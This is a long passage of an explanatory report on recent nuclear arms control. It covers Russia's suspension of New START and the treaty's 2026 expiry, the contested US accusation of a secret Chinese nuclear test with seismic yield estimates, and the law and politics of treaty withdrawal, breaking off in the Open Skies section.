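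The State Department answered that the clause was for specific conditions at specific sites, and that Russia had named none. It also said that Russian inspectors had visas and usable air routes. The department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) adds that Russia had not announced an inspection visit since 25 February 2020. The agreed pause explains most of that gap. But Russia had a year after the pause to request a visit and show that the United States was obstructing it, and it did not try.

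The two sides arranged to discuss inspections at a commission meeting in Egypt in November 2022. Russia called it off four days before the start, blaming the "extremely negative situation in Russian-American relations". This was an example of linkage, which means making one agreement depend on conduct in an unrelated dispute. The United States had used a milder form after the invasion, when it paused its wider dialogue with Russia on strategic stability but kept discussing how to resume inspections.

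On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia had broken the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to reschedule the meeting within 45 days. Russia rejected the findings on 8 February and reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" to New START. On 21 February Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, but stressed that it was not withdrawing.

### What stopped and what continued

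Russia's suspension ended its cooperation on verification, but its foreign ministry promised to keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired and to continue giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States responded in two steps, in March and June 2023. The table shows what each side was doing after the June step.

| Measure | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
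| Limits on warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers | Promised to observe them until February 2026 | Continued to observe them |
| On-site inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas on 1 June 2023 |
| Twice-yearly database | Stopped providing it from March 2023 | Withheld it from 30 March 2023, but published its totals in May |
| Notifications of movements and changes in status | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
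| Telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight | Refused to meet to agree an exchange | Stopped providing it from 1 June 2023 |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Continued | Continued |

It was briefly unclear whether the launch notices in the last row would continue. On 29 March 2023 Ryabkov said that Russia had halted all information exchanges, including advance notice of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). But Morić and Korda found in November 2025 that both countries were still sending launch notices.

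American officials called their own steps countermeasures. International law allows a state to withhold some of what it owes under a treaty to bring a violator back into compliance, as long as the response is proportionate and reversible. Russia did not return to compliance, and the information that Washington withheld was probably worth much less to Moscow than the change it wanted in American policy on Ukraine. By the summer of 2023 the two governments were observing almost the same parts of the treaty, though they disagreed entirely about the law.

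### What the United States could still verify

Satellites could still count launchers and bombers. According to *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, the 1,550-warhead limit was harder to monitor without notifications and inspections.

Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, on 540 missiles and bombers. Routine operations changed the total. For example, when a submarine entered long maintenance and its crew unloaded the missiles, their warheads stopped counting until the submarine returned to service. Notifications had let the United States follow such changes. Without them, Russia could have gone slightly over the limit for a few months, perhaps without intending a build-up, and American analysts might not have been sure whether it had.

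The State Department's annual findings show this uncertainty. For 2022, the department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit all year. It thought Russia was probably below the limit in December and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant. For 2023, it judged that Russia had probably not exceeded the limit. For 2024, its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) concluded that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number at times, but expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would have reduced the uncertainty but not removed it.

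Some American critics thought the department was too generous. Matthew Costlow pointed out that Russia was close to the limit in 2022 and had since deployed missiles that can carry several warheads (Parsie, 2024, *Has New START Reached a Dead End?*). His argument is persuasive for a small excess but less so for a large one, because Russia would have had to move many warheads out of storage and open many missiles, giving satellites and other intelligence more to detect. The evidence supports a serious complaint about verification, but it does not show a breakout, meaning a rapid move past the limits before the other side can respond.

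### Russia's reasons and the American reply

Russia gave several reasons for the suspension, and the most important concerned Ukraine. On 21 February 2023, the Russian Foreign Ministry argued that the United States was openly seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", and that this contradicted the commitments to mutual trust and indivisible security in the treaty's preamble. It called this a fundamental change of circumstances. It also accused the United States of helping Ukraine attack bases that were subject to inspection, and called the American request to visit them cynical.

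When Russia first refused inspections in August 2022, it cited travel restrictions, although a government at war has an understandable reason to keep an enemy's main supplier away from its bomber bases. Russia's conditions for resuming the treaty went well beyond the security of those bases. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and wanted Britain and France to join arms control talks.

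Another Russian complaint was about the treaty itself. To get below the limits, the United States had converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted. Russia said it could not confirm that the conversions met the treaty's rules, and treated this as a material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. American officials replied that they had exhibited the converted equipment and that Russia could examine it as the treaty allowed (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). The complaint may have had some technical merit, but it does not explain the timing, because Russia had already been making it for years when it agreed to extend the treaty in 2021. Russia's objection to American missile defences does not explain the timing either, since it dates from the treaty's signing.

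The American legal case was stronger. New START had a procedure for withdrawal but none for suspension, so Russia had to rely on general treaty law. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits suspension after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the old circumstances were an essential basis for the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiating team for New START, and her colleague Marshall Brown argued that aid to Ukraine met neither condition. Russia's duties to stay below 1,550 warheads and admit inspectors were the same after the invasion as before. A state also generally cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach of international law, and the war began with Russia's invasion.

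No court ever considered these arguments, and winning them would not have reopened any bases to inspectors. Suspension suited Russia politically because withdrawal would have freed the United States from the limits as well. Suspension kept those limits in place and left Moscow something to offer in return for concessions. Parsie reads it as an attempt to gain leverage over American policy on Ukraine. If so, it failed, because the Biden administration refused to trade concessions on Ukraine for arms control. In June 2023 the administration offered arms control talks without preconditions, and Russia reportedly rejected the offer.

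### Putin's offer

On 22 September 2025, less than five months before the treaty expired, Putin said Russia was prepared to observe the central limits for one year after expiry if the United States did the same. This would be a political commitment, since the treaty no longer permitted an extension. The offer did not include a return to inspections.

Trump said in October that it sounded "like a good idea", but his government never formally replied. In an interview published on 8 January 2026, he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires", and promised a better agreement. Five days later, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and a colleague wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that the treaty had constrained the United States while Russia blatantly violated it (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026).

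DiNanno made the official American case on 6 February, the day after the treaty expired. He said that a further extension would not have helped the United States even if it had been legally possible. He mainly argued that the limits covered neither China nor Russia's non-strategic weapons. He also presented the limits as one-sided because Russia had stopped honouring the checks, and called the treaty's end "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint".

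The Trump administration also wanted freedom to enlarge the US nuclear force. Both countries kept more warheads in storage than the treaty let them deploy, and many of their missiles carried fewer than they could hold. The United States could add stored warheads to those missiles, which is called uploading. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, listed this as an option, along with returning converted bombers to a nuclear role and reopening submarine launch tubes, according to the transcript of Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New* (2026). His list slightly supports Russia's old complaint about the conversions, since American officials evidently thought they could reverse some of them.

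Morić and Korda, who wanted to keep the limits, proposed a way to verify them without on-site inspections. They noted that both countries had observed SALT II until 1986 without such inspections, and that satellites had improved enormously since then. Under their proposal, each side would resume data exchanges and open silo doors when the other's satellites passed over. Crews could also expose the front ends of missiles so that satellites could count the warheads. The images could not distinguish nuclear warheads from decoys, but they would show the maximum number of warheads on each missile. The plan's weakness was that it needed far more Russian cooperation than Putin had offered, and a government unwilling to send a list of its missiles might not agree to expose them to satellites.

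Gottemoeller warned the Senate Armed Services Committee on 3 February that if the United States ignored Putin's offer and began deploying more warheads, Russia could quickly pull ahead. Morić and Korda thought that without limits the two countries might be able to double their deployed warheads in only a few years. In the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control Experts Welcome Putin’s Proposal for the U.S. and Russia* (2025), its director, Daryl Kimball, welcomed the offer on the day Putin made it and said that more nuclear weapons would make nobody safer. *Beware Russia Bearing Arms Control Gifts*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, was more cautious and urged American officials to ask why Putin was making the offer now and what they would gain or lose by accepting.

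A one-year pledge would have constrained the United States fairly little. Yeaw said after the treaty expired that the government had not yet decided whether to use any of the options he listed. The limits did not cover stored warheads, so the United States could have kept planning to upload them. Reopening submarine tubes would have been harder, because in March 2023 the United States was already using all 800 of its permitted launchers and bombers. The benefits would also have been modest, because Russia had stopped honouring its inspection duties and the United States could only partly check whether it was keeping its promise. Still, DiNanno went too far in calling the restraint "unilateral". Although Russia had abandoned verification, the State Department itself had found no large Russian force above the limits.

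### Expiry and a disputed understanding

On 4 February 2026 Russia's foreign ministry complained that the United States had deliberately left Putin's proposal unanswered. Its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) declared that neither party was bound any longer by the treaty or by the parallel promises to observe its limits, and that both were free to choose their next steps. New START expired the next day.

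That same day, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* suggested that the limits might survive. Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had discussed the treaty with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi, on the sidelines of talks about Ukraine. One source said both sides would observe its terms for at least six months while they negotiated a new agreement. An American official said the arrangement could only be a "handshake" deal, and two sources cautioned that both presidents still had to approve the plan.

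The public statements did not match. Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said she was not aware of any such deal. Trump wrote that New START was badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and that American experts should work on a new treaty. On 6 February the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed an "understanding" that both sides would act responsibly and begin negotiations as soon as possible. In the remarks Axios quoted, he made no promise about warhead numbers.

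Russia's position then softened. Its foreign ministry had declared both countries free of all obligations to observe the limits, but a week later, on 11 February, Lavrov told parliament that Russia would respect them as long as the United States did. Liang reported that he also said he had reason to believe Washington was in no hurry to abandon them. The Abu Dhabi talks may explain the change. But Russia could also have made this pledge without any understanding with the United States, since it lost little by waiting for the United States to move first.

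At the Hudson Institute in Washington on 17 February, an interviewer asked Yeaw whether the two governments had an informal agreement to keep observing the treaty. "I know of no such agreement," he replied, and added that the decision was still the president's. RFE/RL's *New START* reported this as a flat rejection. Yeaw's answer is good evidence that the State Department had no agreement to carry out, but weaker evidence about what Witkoff and Kushner told the Russians, because the department's arms control officials had taken no active part in the Abu Dhabi talks. At the end of February, Russia had a public, conditional pledge in place and the United States had made none.

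## Why is the ban on nuclear tests in doubt?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, yet none of the five nuclear powers that signed it has openly set off a nuclear explosion since that year. The United States now accuses two of them, Russia and China, of conducting secret tests too small for the world's monitoring stations to identify. Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response.

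### A ban that never took legal effect

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the nuclear powers that joined it moved theirs underground. Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, according to Kimball's speech *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Each then observed a moratorium, a promise not to test that it can end at any time.

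The 1996 treaty would have made these promises permanent and binding. Its negotiators in Geneva needed a consensus but did not reach one. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, recounts that supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996.

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it. This rule was meant to bring in every country able to build a bomb, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto. Nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but are not parties. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and all three have tested nuclear weapons since 1996.

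President Bill Clinton signed the treaty for the United States, but in October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against it, and it needed a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests, and that the United States might need to test its ageing warheads to be sure they still worked. Supporters answered that the country could keep its warheads reliable using laboratory experiments and computer simulations, and that a test small enough to hide would have little military value. No president has asked the Senate to vote again.

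Russia ratified the test ban treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023. Its officials said they were putting Russia in the same position as the United States, and that it would not test unless the United States did. The legal effect was small, since the treaty was not in force, and Russia remained a signatory and kept its monitoring stations. But the revocation came nine months after Russia suspended New START, and it made the test ban treaty even less likely to enter into force.

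The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already operates most of the planned monitoring network, with 307 of an eventual 337 facilities certified (CTBTO, 2026). Some detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive material. But the organisation cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspicious event until the treaty enters into force.

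### What "zero yield" means

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion but does not define the term. During the negotiations, some nuclear powers wanted to exempt very small explosions, but they eventually accepted a ban with no exemptions, known as zero yield. An explosion's yield is the energy it releases, measured as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount.

In a nuclear weapon, splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. This chain reaction is supercritical if it grows from one generation of neutrons to the next, and subcritical if it dies out. The State Department reads the treaty as banning any test that produces a "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction", according to the Arms Control Association. Under that reading, scientists may compress plutonium with conventional explosives, as the United States does in Nevada, if the reaction stays subcritical. They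 may not conduct hydronuclear tests, in which the reaction becomes slightly supercritical, even though the nuclear energy released may be less than the energy from a few kilograms of TNT.

No nuclear power that signed the treaty publicly claims a right to conduct hydronuclear tests. A group of senior figures who support the treaty stated in CTBTO (2019) that all its signatories share the zero-yield reading. But governments disagree about compliance. The State Department has for years accused Russia of conducting supercritical tests, which Russia denies. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because the conventional explosive in such an experiment can release more energy than the chain reaction, so a forbidden experiment can look like a permitted one from a distance.

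How much a government gains by cheating depends on the size of the test. A 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, summarised in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), found that a hydronuclear test would help mainly with safety and with checking computer models of a weapon. Explosions under 100 tons could also help to develop simple low-yield weapons. Explosions between 100 and 1,000 tons could help designers to improve the implosion systems that set off a warhead and to prove compact designs.

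### Trump's instruction and the accusation against China

On 30 October 2025 Trump wrote that he had told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the Defense Department, is responsible for testing warheads. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant test flights of missiles. Statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle which he meant.

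On 6 February 2026, in the Geneva speech in which he defended the end of New START, DiNanno said Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke their moratoria. He accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and muffling the explosions to hide its activity. His explanation suggests that the United States might conduct small tests like those it alleges, but he did not announce any test.

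China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The ministry urged the five nuclear powers to renew their commitment to the moratorium.

Yeaw said at the Hudson Institute on 17 February that the explosion took place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of about 2.75. It was recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, more than 700 kilometres from Lop Nur, China's test site in the western region of Xinjiang. China's ten documented tests there between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Each whole step in magnitude means waves ten times larger, so even the weakest of those tests shook the ground over a hundred times as strongly as the 2020 event.

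The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, first said that its network had detected nothing on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far below that level. Floyd said the data alone could not show what had caused them. The two statements are compatible, because a station can record a tremor without recording enough to identify its source.

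### How large an explosion could it have been?

Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude with formulas based on past tests. Frode Ringdal and colleagues published a common one in 1992, using Soviet tests in Kazakhstan:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

Here m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotonnes, or thousands of tonnes of TNT. The formula assumes a coupled explosion, in which the device sits tightly against hard rock. It is only a rough guide for very small explosions, because most of the tests used to derive it were thousands of times larger. For a magnitude of 2.75, log₁₀(Y) is (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or about −2.27. The yield is about 0.0054 kilotonnes, or a little over 5 tonnes. Mines often use that much conventional explosive in a blast.

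The calculation changes if China decoupled the explosion by setting it off inside a large underground chamber. The gas then spreads out before it pushes on the walls. If the chamber is large enough, the surrounding rock flexes rather than breaking, and much less of the energy travels away as seismic waves.

The largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, according to Liang's account of the Academy study. The study predicted a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock, where China conducted its earlier tests at Lop Nur. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like chambers. Multiplying 5.4 tonnes by each factor gives the yields in this table.

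| Where the explosion took place | Reduction in apparent yield | Actual yield at magnitude 2.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly packed in hard rock | None | About 5 tonnes |
| Long, tunnel-like chamber | 5 to 10 times | About 27 to 54 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | About 110 to 220 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt, best case | 70 times | About 380 tonnes |

These figures could be too low. Seismologists often apply the decoupling factor to the size of the waves rather than to the yield. If the waves are 20 to 40 times smaller, the formula above would allow a hard-rock explosion of roughly 300 to 740 tonnes. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a cavity might hide hundreds of tons or even a kilotonne.

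Decoupling an explosion is difficult in practice. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kilotonne explosion takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. To dig it, China would have had to remove more than 30,000 cubic metres of rock without attracting attention. Vaporised material could also leak through cracks and reveal the test, and hard rock is more likely to crack than salt. A 200-tonne explosion would need a cavity about a fifth as large by volume, which would be easier to dig and conceal.

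### What independent experts found

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 9:18. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and produces mainly compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground. An earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault and usually produces stronger shear waves, which move the ground sideways. The signal had strong compressional waves, as an explosion would. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

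The location is uncertain too. The CTBTO's estimated positions for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and both are more than 100 kilometres from the old test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). These distances would count against the accusation if the positions were exact, but NORSAR could not determine the location precisely either.

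Kitov, a seismologist, searched the network's data for a wide area around Lop Nur from 21 to 23 June 2020. He looked for signals that resemble those of known events, a method that can detect weaker signals than the CTBTO's routine analysis. He found 30 events, though no analyst had checked them individually. Most happened during local working hours, which suggests mining or other industry. Small tremors are therefore common in the region, and recording one on a particular day is weak evidence of a nuclear test.

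American officials may know more than they have published. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy expert, told NPR that he took the claim seriously because secret intelligence might support it and because Lop Nur had been very active for years. Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings. But TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the State Department's compliance report of April 2025, almost five years after the event, did not mention such a test. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, adds that other governments have not confirmed the accusation.

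The public evidence is consistent with a small nuclear test set off in an underground cavity to muffle its seismic signal, but also with a conventional blast or an earthquake, so it does not establish that China broke the ban.

An inspection soon after the event might have answered the question, since inspectors can look for radioactive gases that seep up from an underground explosion. But the treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so inspectors would have needed a better idea of where to look. The most useful gases also decay within weeks or months, so inspectors today would have much less to find.

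### Three inspections or seven

The two superpowers had already argued over how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all tests, including underground ones, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, while inspections created opportunities for espionage. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The talks failed, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year left underground tests legal.

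Neither number came from a scientific calculation. Suppose 70 tremors a year remained unexplained and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 10 percent chance of finding it with seven visits and about a 4 percent chance with three. They would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors, and even a small chance of exposure might deter a government from cheating. Seismologists could estimate these chances, but each government had to decide how much risk to accept.

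Daley draws on political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In Gallagher's account, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable judgments, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and some use real uncertainty to get the outcome they already want. Decoupling was a real way to cheat, but how well it would work depended on the rock, how the cavity was built and whether anything leaked. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard decoupling was and what a government would suffer if caught.

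The later disputes fit this account well. Monitoring has improved greatly since 1963. Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin wrote in a 2020 report, which Liang cites, that records of earlier explosions at known test sites may allow the network to detect new ones of a few tons or less. Yet senators made much the same argument about hidden tests in 1999, and American officials are making it again. Kimball starts from the same uncertainty but concludes that governments should bring the treaty into force so that inspections become possible.

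Still, a demand for stricter verification can be sincere. If tests with yields of a few hundred tons can improve a warhead, as the Academy study found, a government has good reason to worry about failing to detect one. China has conducted 45 known tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China probably has more to learn from each new test. For the same reason, the United States could end up worse off by resuming tests if China and Russia followed.

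### Threats and contacts since the accusation

Kimball said in October 2026 that no state was openly violating the treaty. Trump had not carried out his threat by then. According to NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September to get better at detecting decoupled tests, the kind it accuses China of conducting. The treaty allows experiments with conventional explosives.

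Russia has also threatened to test. In November its envoy to international organisations in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said that nuclear testing might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would respond (Moskva 24, *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире*, 2026). The monitoring network also has money problems (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026).

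Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites without waiting for the treaty. Visitors could place radiation detectors beside an experiment to determine whether the chain reaction had become supercritical, which distant seismometers cannot do. The visits would cover only the experiments a government chose to show, and could not settle what happened in 2020.

American and Chinese officials have discussed something similar, reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. China first raised the idea in meetings this year, according to a CNN report cited in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The two sides also discussed visits to test sites, according to Guancha's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, but the contacts were informal and had produced no agreement. The dialogue on nuclear risks that the three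 presidents promised in Shenzhen in November could take up the idea, but they set no timetable for it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

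## Why is it easier to leave a treaty than to join one?

The test ban treaty still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs, thirty years after governments began signing it. Leaving a treaty is much quicker. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. Six months later the treaty was over, although Russia objected and the Senate never voted on the exit. Negotiators deliberately make leaving easy because few governments will limit their weapons without a way out. The difference is larger in the United States, where joining a treaty takes the consent of two-thirds of the Senate but presidents have ended treaties on their own authority.

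### What the exit clauses require

Most arms control treaties use a withdrawal formula that negotiators adopted for the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests. The ABM Treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have "jeopardized its supreme interests" (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). The party must give notice and state what the events are.

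| Treaty | Test for leaving | Notice | Who receives it | Who has given notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Supreme interests | Three months | All other parties and the UN Security Council | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Supreme interests | Six months | The other party | United States, December 2001 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Supreme interests | Six months | The other party | United States, February 2019 |
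| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | None | At least six months | A depositary (Canada or Hungary) and all other parties | United States, May 2020; Russia, June 2021 |
| New START, 2010 | Supreme interests | Three months | The other party | Nobody |

The important words in the formula are "if it decides". Helfer (2012) observes in *Terminating Treaties* that arms control agreements are unusual in asking a state to explain its withdrawal, but generally let the same state judge whether its reasons are good enough. Other governments can criticize the explanation but cannot block the withdrawal.

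The test is therefore loose enough to cover very different situations. In 2019 the United States justified leaving the INF Treaty by alleging that Russia's 9M729 missile violated it. In 2001 Bush argued that the ABM Treaty hindered the United States from building defences against missiles from terrorists or hostile states, which were not parties to the treaty. He did not accuse Russia of breaking it. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but acknowledged that the treaty allowed it.

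North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the only case where governments have disputed whether an exit took legal effect. It gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules, lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no rule for pausing a notice and restarting it ten years later. If the 1993 suspension amounted to a revocation, North Korea owed another three months' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal. Their objection did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006. If Iran's parliament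 passes one of its bills to leave the treaty, Iran will also have to give three months' notice.

Leaving a treaty would be harder without an exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that lacks one unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice. Humphrey Waldock's early draft of the rule, written for the UN's legal experts, would have made disarmament treaties permanent unless they provided otherwise. His colleagues could not agree on his list of treaty types, and the final article names none. Even so, a government would have had a hard case to argue if it wanted to leave a disarmament treaty that had no exit clause.

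Helfer explains that a departing state must keep complying with the treaty until its notice period ends, and that it remains responsible for any earlier breach. The notice period is meant to stop a government from leaving one day and doing what the treaty forbids the next.

### Leaving because the other side broke the treaty

A government that thinks its partner has cheated can also rely on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which covers material breach. A material breach is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits such a breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. If the treaty has more members, the other parties must agree unanimously to end it. A member especially affected by the breach can act alone, but only to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

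This route is more demanding than an exit clause. The accuser has to point to an actual breach and notify the other party, then normally wait three months. If the accused objects, the two must look for a peaceful settlement. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

In February 2019 the United States suspended the INF Treaty immediately, citing a material breach by Russia, and also gave six months' notice under the exit clause. With the treaty suspended, the notice period lost much of its effect. In March the Pentagon said it would start making parts for ground-launched missiles, which the treaty had forbidden until the suspension. The treaty ended under the exit clause that August, before anyone had ruled on the alleged breach.

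Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, is narrower still. Russia relied on it to suspend New START, which had no suspension clause. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that legal scholars disagree about whether the rule is valid and when it applies. The International Court of Justice applied the rule strictly in 1997, when Hungary tried to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary cited the end of communism, the project's poor economics and new environmental knowledge. The court held that none of these changed the treaty's obligations radically enough. A government whose treaty has an ordinary exit clause has little reason to make this argument, unless it wants to stop meeting its own obligations without releasing the other side from theirs.

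### Sixty-seven senators or one president

If all 100 American senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 opponents can defeat it. A president usually has to win over members of the other party, and some presidents have to concede more than others to get those votes.

*Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains the difference with a formal model and paired comparisons of treaties. Most senators and voters cannot easily judge whether an arms control treaty is safe, so they look at who recommends it. For sceptics, support from a hawkish president, who would normally resist cuts in weapons, is much better evidence than support from a dovish one, who might support almost any treaty. A dovish president can make up for this by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators, who typically want more defence spending in return, in areas the treaty does not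 cover. The paper calls this extra cost a ratification premium and concludes that doves do not necessarily fail more often than hawks but must concede more to win the same support.

Two recent treaties fit the argument. In 2003 the Senate approved Bush's Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty by 95 votes to none, without his having to offer anything in return. In 2010 Barack Obama promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, clearly to win votes for New START, which still passed by only 71 to 26. The two cases differed in other ways too, since Bush's treaty had no verification rules to argue about and the parties had grown further apart by 2010.

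The concessions a president makes to win support for a treaty can also work against its purpose. To win support for the 1963 test ban, John F. Kennedy promised the military a vigorous programme of underground testing, which the treaty left legal. The United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after the ban. Such concessions are not always enough to win ratification. Bill Clinton offered a large programme to maintain warheads without testing, but the Senate still rejected the 1996 test ban treaty.

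A president who wants to leave a treaty doesn't have to win any votes. The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but has no procedure for ending them, and modern presidents have claimed that power. In December 1978 Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued to stop Jimmy Carter from ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, and a year later the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who held the power. In 2002, 32 members of the House challenged Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and a federal court also dismissed their case.

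Some other countries have constitutions that give the legislature a say in leaving treaties (Helfer, 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*). Moldova's parliament has the power to end international treaties, and Estonia's must approve exit from several kinds, including those that create military obligations. In South Africa, a court ruled in 2017 that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice of withdrawal. This check works only if the legislature is willing to refuse. Russia's parliament also has to approve withdrawals from treaties it has ratified, but within weeks it passed Putin's bill to leave the Open Skies Treaty.

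Requiring a simple majority of the Senate to approve withdrawal would probably not have saved the INF Treaty or Open Skies, because Trump's party controlled the Senate in 2019 and 2020. If leaving had required the same two-thirds vote as joining, both exits would have been much harder.

### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty entered into force almost ten years after it was signed, but the United States later left it in six months. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their military sites from the air. Khrushchev rejected the idea, and the George H. W. Bush administration revived it in 1989, according to *An Open Question* (Frank, 2020). Governments signed the treaty in March 1992, but it could not take effect until Russia and Belarus ratified it. They did so in November 2001, and it entered into force on 1 January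 2002.

The treaty required each member to accept a yearly quota of observation flights: 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 each for Germany, France and Britain. The host country's officials flew with the visitors, and any member could obtain the images. American and Russian satellites could do much of the same work, so the flights were worth more to the many European members that had no such satellites.

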